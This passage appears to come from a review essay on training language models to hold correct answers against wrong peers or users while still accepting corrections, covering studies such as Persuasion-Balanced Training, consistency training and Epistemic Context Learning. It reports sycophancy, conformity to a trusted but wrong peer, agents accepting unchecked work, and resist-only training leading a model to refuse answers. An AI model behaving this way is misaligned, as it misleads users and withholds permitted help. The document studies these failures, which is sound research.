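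These results don't prove that SFT taught only copying. The test questions were new, but the peers followed the same rules as in training, so the benchmark can't separate judgement from familiarity with those rules. A more direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, the first with peers who are mostly right and the second with peers who are mostly wrong, then show both copies the same new peers. If the first copy followed the new peers and the second rejected them, the copies would have learned how their training peers behaved. The same test would be useful for models trained with GRPO, which could also have picked up regularities in the examples.

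SFT might do better if each target showed how to solve the problem and check the peers' answer, because the model would have more than the answer to imitate. Song and colleagues' experiment therefore shows the weakness of SFT on bare answers but is less informative about SFT in general.

### Peers, debates and filters in GRPO training

The two GRPO versions in the table of methods provide the clearest evidence that training with peers helps. Models trained without peers in their prompts were slightly more accurate when answering alone (67.0% against 65.6%) but lost twice as much accuracy when peers appeared. Training with peers improved accuracy under pressure in all five models, by about 4 to 8 points for the Qwen models and about 1 point for the Llama models.

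Both versions were similarly accurate alone, so the difference in how much accuracy they lost under peer pressure can't come from one having more right answers to lose. Prompt length may explain part of the difference. The models trained without peers had not been trained on prompts containing earlier rounds and other participants' answers, and Hu and Qu found that even neutral text can disrupt a model's answers. Training a third version on prompts with filler text of the same length would show how much of the difference comes from the peers themselves.

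Song and colleagues also tried to make the models debate with themselves. A debate prompt asked for an exchange between voices with labels such as "Curious" and "Sceptical" before the answer. The reward combined three scores:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{corr}} R_{\text{corr}} + \lambda_{\text{fmt}} R_{\text{fmt}} + \lambda_{\text{iv}} R_{\text{iv}}$$

The first score was for a correct answer and the second for following the format. The third, for the inner voices, rose if the reply contained distinct voices and returned to an earlier voice. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each score.

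Among the models trained with peers, those that practised debating scored 61.7% alone and 57.0% with peers, about four points lower on both than those trained with the plain prompt and reward. The drop with peers was 4.7 points, nearly the same for both groups. One likely reason debate practice didn't help is that the third score measured whether a reply looked like a debate, not whether the debate exposed a mistake. A model can alternate between two voices without checking the answer. The paper reports that the debate prompt with a reward only for correct answers improved robustness by about 1% over the untrained models, so the prompt may have done less harm than the extra rewards.

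The researchers also tried training only on harder questions. One filter kept the questions on which the model was less confident than usual. To measure confidence, they ran the model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the probabilities it gave to each option. They then calculated the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many options. The other filter kept only the questions that the model had first answered wrongly. These are the average accuracies in percent for the three Qwen models, with the plain prompt and a reward for correct answers:

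| Training questions | Alone | With peers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.5 | 65.0 |
| Low confidence only | 68.7 | 56.5 |
| First answer wrong only | 68.2 | 50.8 |

(For Llama-3.2-3B, the results under the two filters are identical on every dataset, which looks like a copying error.)

The filters hardly changed accuracy when the models answered alone, but greatly reduced it when they answered with peers. After training only on questions they had first got wrong, the Qwen models were less accurate with peers than before any training, when they averaged 53.2%. This filter causes the opposite problem to training with peers who are always wrong. The model's own first answer is wrong in every example, so no example trains it to keep a correct one. Any peer who agrees with that first answer is also wrong, so agreement becomes a sign of error in the training data.

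Smaller training sets may also have contributed, but they would probably have lowered the model's accuracy when it answered alone, too. A developer who wants to focus on difficult examples should therefore still include many questions that the model answers correctly alone, with peers who try to persuade it to change its answer.

### Training against a user's opinion

Before researchers trained models on peers' answers, they trained them against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that models would agree with false sums if the user did, even when they could otherwise identify the sums as wrong. In Google's PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters, sycophancy on questions of opinion increased with model size and with training to follow instructions.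 To reduce it, Wei and colleagues generated training examples from public language tasks and added users' opinions, so that models would learn to answer regardless of those opinions.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tests Bias-augmented Consistency Training, in which a model answers a plain prompt and is then trained to give the same answer when the prompt includes an irrelevant cue, such as a user's opinion. Because the model generates its own training answers, developers can refresh the data whenever the model changes. A second version trains the model to keep its internal activations the same instead of its output. Training on outputs gave stronger protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

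Consistency training suits cues that should never affect the answer, but peers' answers are often relevant. If the model first gives a wrong answer and the peers then give the right one, consistency training would use the wrong answer as its target. A model that learned this perfectly would never change its answer, so its resistance would be 100% and its receptivity zero. Wei and colleagues' approach carries a similar risk if the training examples always treat other people's opinions as irrelevant. The targets in KAIROS avoid this problem because they come from an answer key.

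Apparently no published study has tested whether either method carries over from a single user to a majority of peers. Huang and Zhang's results give some reason to doubt that it would, since how far a model moved under one kind of user pressure barely predicted how far it moved under another. Researchers could test this by training a model on user opinions alone, then measuring its resistance to peers who are unanimously wrong and its receptivity to peers who are unanimously right.

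## Training a model both to hold out and to give way

Consistency training only teaches a model to keep its answer. To also learn when to change it, the model needs examples of both keeping and changing answers. The prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested mostly made models more resistant but less receptive. Training might do better if it teaches the model to use other evidence, such as how plausible it rates each answer or how often each peer has been right.

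### Preference pairs in both directions

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, developed Persuasion-Balanced Training. The model learns from pairs of replies to the same conversation, one better than the other. For the ice cube question, the pairs might look like this:

| Model's earlier answer | Partner argues for | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
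|---|---|---|---|
| Heat moves to the ice (right) | Cold moves to the hand | Keeps its answer | Switches |
| Cold moves to the hand (wrong) | Heat moves to the ice | Switches | Keeps its answer |

The partner disagrees in both rows, so neither "always switch" nor "never switch" fits the two pairs.

To produce such pairs automatically, the researchers had two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, discuss trivia questions:

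1. Both models answer separately, because a model that sees the other's first answer usually adopts it.
2. They then take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader writes one reply that appeals to logic, one to emotion and one to its own credibility. The listener writes one stubborn reply and one agreeable one.
3. Each reply starts its own branch of the conversation, which ends when the models agree or after four turns.
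4. A program scores every reply and pairs up those that answer the same message differently.

The score of a reply $y$ is

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies that directly follow it. If a right answer leads to two more right answers, it scores 3. If a wrong answer leads to one right and one wrong answer, it scores 1, so the program prefers the first reply. Pairs that taught resistance were more common, and the researchers discarded some of them to balance the two kinds.

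The model first imitates the preferred replies and then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^w)}{\pi_0(y^w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^l)}{\pi_0(y^l)}\right)$$

Here $y^w$ is the preferred reply and $y^l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a reply, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability before DPO. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't require the model to write new replies during training, so pairs from two small models could also be used to train the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

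### One-sided and balanced training

For comparison, the researchers trained some models only on pairs that reward resisting and others only on pairs that reward accepting. They then tested all of them on new trivia conversations. In half, the conversation so far contained the right answer and the partner argued for a wrong one. In the other half, it was the reverse. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

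| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, partner wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, partner right | Llama-3.1-70B, partner wrong | Llama-3.1-70B, partner right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept only | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist only | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Balanced training made both Llama models better at resisting wrong partners without making them worse at accepting corrections. For Mistral-7B, it raised accuracy from 25.3% to 53.0% when the partner was wrong and lowered it from 65.6% to 59.2% when the partner was right. That is a gain of about four points for each point lost, whereas most of Hussain and Nielbo's prompts lost more than they gained on MMLU.

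After resist-only training, the 70B model accepted hardly any corrections and resisted no better than before. In some training runs it learned to refuse to answer, which also cut its average accuracy when answering alone from 73.1% to 43.9%. This training could still look successful on a test that measured only resistance. When a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained 70B model's accuracy fell by 33 points and the resist-only model's by only 0.4. But the resist-only model started much lower, so it ended at 43.5%, little better than the untrained model's 40.1%. The model with balanced training scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

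Balanced training made the smaller models less accurate when they answered alone, though, by 3.5 points for Mistral-7B and 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. It is also unclear how much the models learned from their partners. Averaged over both halves of the test, the balanced models scored only 1 to 6 points higher than they did when answering a different sample of trivia questions alone. A model that ignored its partner might therefore have done nearly as well, unless the test conversations contained harder questions.

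Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found a sign that the trained models weigh the two answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, they could predict 96% of its decisions to switch answers or keep its own from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and its partner's. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. This is a sensible way to decide, but it offers little protection against a wrong answer to which the model gives a high probability, such as a common misconception.

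A later paper, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), also trains models both to hold out and to give way. It adds a third kind of example, a plain question without any persuasion, which might help preserve the model's accuracy when it answers alone. The training template in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) only teaches the model to hold out. The model states the correct answer, names the rhetorical tactic in the opposing argument and says it is keeping its answer.

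### Pairs of agents

Training both ways also changed how two models worked together. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker, untrained Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered alone, and then the two discussed the question for up to four turns. The model that spoke first had to respond to the other's answer, so it was the first to face persuasion. When the untrained 70B model went first, the 8B model often talked it out of right answers, and the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower than when the 8B model went first.

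With a balanced 70B model, average accuracy over both orders rose from 71.7% to about 74%, and the order mattered much less. The same was true on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of common-sense reasoning. There, the pair with the trained model scored 77.7% in the worse order, up from 73.2% for the untrained pair, and both pairs scored 78.5% in the better order.

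In all these experiments the model faced one partner, not a majority. A model that compares the plausibility of two answers might still do so when six peers repeat the wrong one, but the repetition could also make that answer seem more plausible. Nobody appears to have tested a model trained this way against a false majority.

### What a model learns when one peer is always right

*Epistemic Context Learning* does use several peers, and begins by showing how training with them can go wrong. In its first experiment, the model saw five earlier rounds and a current question, each with answers from two peers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and rewarded only correct final answers. They then changed the peers' behaviour in the test. These are its accuracy percentages on MATH-500:

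| Peers on the current question | Peers give answers only | Peers show their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| Roles swapped: the reliable peer is wrong, the other right | 62.2 | 81.1 |
| Both wrong | 5.4 | 48.7 |

The same model scored 64.9% after training without peers. When both answers were wrong, training with peers therefore left the model worse than training without them. This was predictable, because one of the two answers in every training example was right, so the model never had to find a third. The figures are rough, since every score is a multiple of 1/37, which suggests a test set of 37 questions. In that case, 5.4% would be two right answers.

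The small drop when the peers swapped roles shows that the model had mostly ignored the earlier rounds. It judged the current answers instead, which worked well when one was right. The paper treats this as a fault because a model that can't judge the current answers would do better to consider which peers had been right before.

### Learning whom to trust

The remedy separates these two judgements into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the earlier rounds and names the most reliable peer. In the second, it sees the current question, the peers' answers and its choice from the first stage, but not the earlier rounds. Training rewards the model for naming the reliable peer in the first stage and for answering correctly in the second.

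Keeping the current question out of the first stage mattered. When the researchers added the reward for naming the peer to ordinary one-stage training, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy with peers that gave only answers fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The researchers found that the model was using the current answers, instead of the record, to guess which peer was reliable. With two stages and both rewards, accuracy rose to 81.1%, and to 100% when the peers showed their reasoning.

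The main experiments used four peers, one reliable, and harder questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA. In the adversarial version, the reliable peer always argued for the right answer and the other three argued for wrong ones. When the peers' reasoning was visible, Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% on MMLU-Pro after two-stage training, compared with 78.9% after training without a history. Larger models used the two stages without training, and Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 87.8% to 98.9%.

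For Qwen3-4B, the gain on MMLU-Pro seems to come more from the two-stage prompt than from the training, since the untrained model also scored 90.0% with that prompt. Training helped more on GPQA, where it raised accuracy from 57.5% to 70.0%. The test sets are small (90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA), so one GPQA question changes accuracy by 2.5 points.

The adversarial test is also easier than it looks. A program that copied the peer with the perfect record would score 100%. And in the example the researchers print, the three wrong peers each choose a different answer, so they don't form a false majority.

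### What a track record has to contain

A peer's track record is useful only if the model can tell which earlier answers were right. In the printed example, the earlier rounds contain questions and answers but no answer key, so the model has to judge the answers itself. After training, Qwen3-4B named the reliable peer at least 96.7% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only about half the time on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. A small model thus gets the least help from the record on hard questions, where it most needs a reliable peer. A developer who knows which earlier answers were right should include that information in the prompt.

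The record also has to be long enough to show which peer is more reliable. Two earlier rounds were enough to improve accuracy in these experiments, but only because the peers differed so much in reliability. If one real peer is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the better peer has the better record after five independent rounds only about 64% of the time. They tie in 21% of cases, and the worse peer is ahead in 14%.

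Finally, at least one peer has to be able to answer questions that the model can't. In a more natural version of the experiment, the peers were four real models, with Gemini 3 Flash as the strong one. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro gained little from that peer, probably because they could already answer most of the questions it could.

### When the trusted peer is wrong

Trust in a good record can replace conformity to a majority with conformity to one peer. The researchers tested this on untrained larger models by making the reliable peer wrong on the current question, first with another peer right and then with all of them wrong. These are the accuracy percentages on GPQA, with answer-only peers and a first stage that names the most trustworthy one:

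| | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 77.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Trusted peer right | 82.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Trusted peer wrong, another right | 62.5 | 75.0 | 35.0 |
| All peers wrong | 45.0 | 72.5 | 35.0 |
| All peers wrong, model's own reasoning added | 65.0 | 80.0 | 55.0 |

Gemini gave up most of the correct answers it could have found by itself. It did no better when another peer had the right answer, so it seems to have followed the trusted peer regardless of what the others answered. *Epistemic Context Learning* rightly presents this drop as proof that models use the record, but the drop also shows how much accuracy they can lose by doing so. GPT-5-mini lost much less, perhaps because it checked the trusted answer more carefully.

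By a rough calculation, Gemini does better with the trusted peer than alone only if the peer errs on less than 12% of questions. This assumes that Gemini scores 97.5% when the peer is right and 35% when it is wrong. A perfect record over five rounds doesn't guarantee that the peer is reliable enough. If nothing else is known about the peer, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of a sixth right answer at $(5+1)/(5+2)$, or about 86%, and the chance of an error at about 14%.

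When all the peers were wrong, no model matched its accuracy when answering alone. All three did worse than when they saw the same peers without any history, by 5 points for GPT-5-mini and 37.5 for Gemini. Adding the model's own independent reasoning to the second stage helped, much as keeping a first answer in view helped some models against a false majority, but Gemini still scored 35 points lower than when answering alone.

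The researchers suggest adding adversarial examples to the training. They did not report how the small models with two-stage training perform when every peer is wrong, so it is unknown whether this training fixes the drop to 5.4% that motivated it. Training would probably need to include such cases, where the peers' list lacks the right answer, so that the model has to keep solving the question itself.

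### Keeping the record up to date

Peers can also change. An agent may get a new model or a broken tool, or an attacker may take it over after it has earned a good record. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep the record outside the language model and update it whenever the right answer becomes known. For questions of a single type, their update rule reduces to

$$s_{\text{new}} = \gamma s + \eta c$$

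where $s$ is a peer's reliability score, $c$ is $+1$ if the peer was right and $-1$ if it was wrong, $\eta$ sets the size of each step, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes old results fade. With the invented values $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, a peer that starts at zero and is right ten times in a row reaches about 6.5. Five errors in a row then push its score below zero, whereas a plain count of right minus wrong answers would still stand at five.

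The full system keeps separate evidence of each peer's reliability for different kinds of question, since a peer may be good at mathematics and poor at finding facts. It also records which peers tend to be right or wrong together, which could help it discount agreement among peers that are effectively copies of one another. In a test that changed which peer was reliable, the system raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 46.2% to 71.1%. However, it needs feedback on whether each peer was right, and its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose with the amount of feedback. It also cannot predict a reliable peer's first mistake.

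In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), agents chose which peer's answer to read, and a memory of past results changed their choices without a detectable gain in accuracy. Even after finding a good peer, an agent still has to recognise when that peer's answer is better than its own.

### Rewarding a check of the peer's work

Where peers can show their work, training can reward a model for checking it. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents reviewed each other's work under a rule to accept it only after receiving the complete work log. The reward penalises accepting work without the log, even if the work is correct, and favours a correct verdict when the log has arrived. In a setting where messages were too short to carry the log, training cut the share of rounds in which both agents accepted anyway from 65.0% to 1.0%. The trained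 agents still accepted work when the full log arrived, in 92.3% of cases compared with 92.0% before training. The experiment covers one environment and only pairs of agents, and the agents judged each other's work instead of revising their own answers, so it does not show whether the same kind of reward would help against a false majority.
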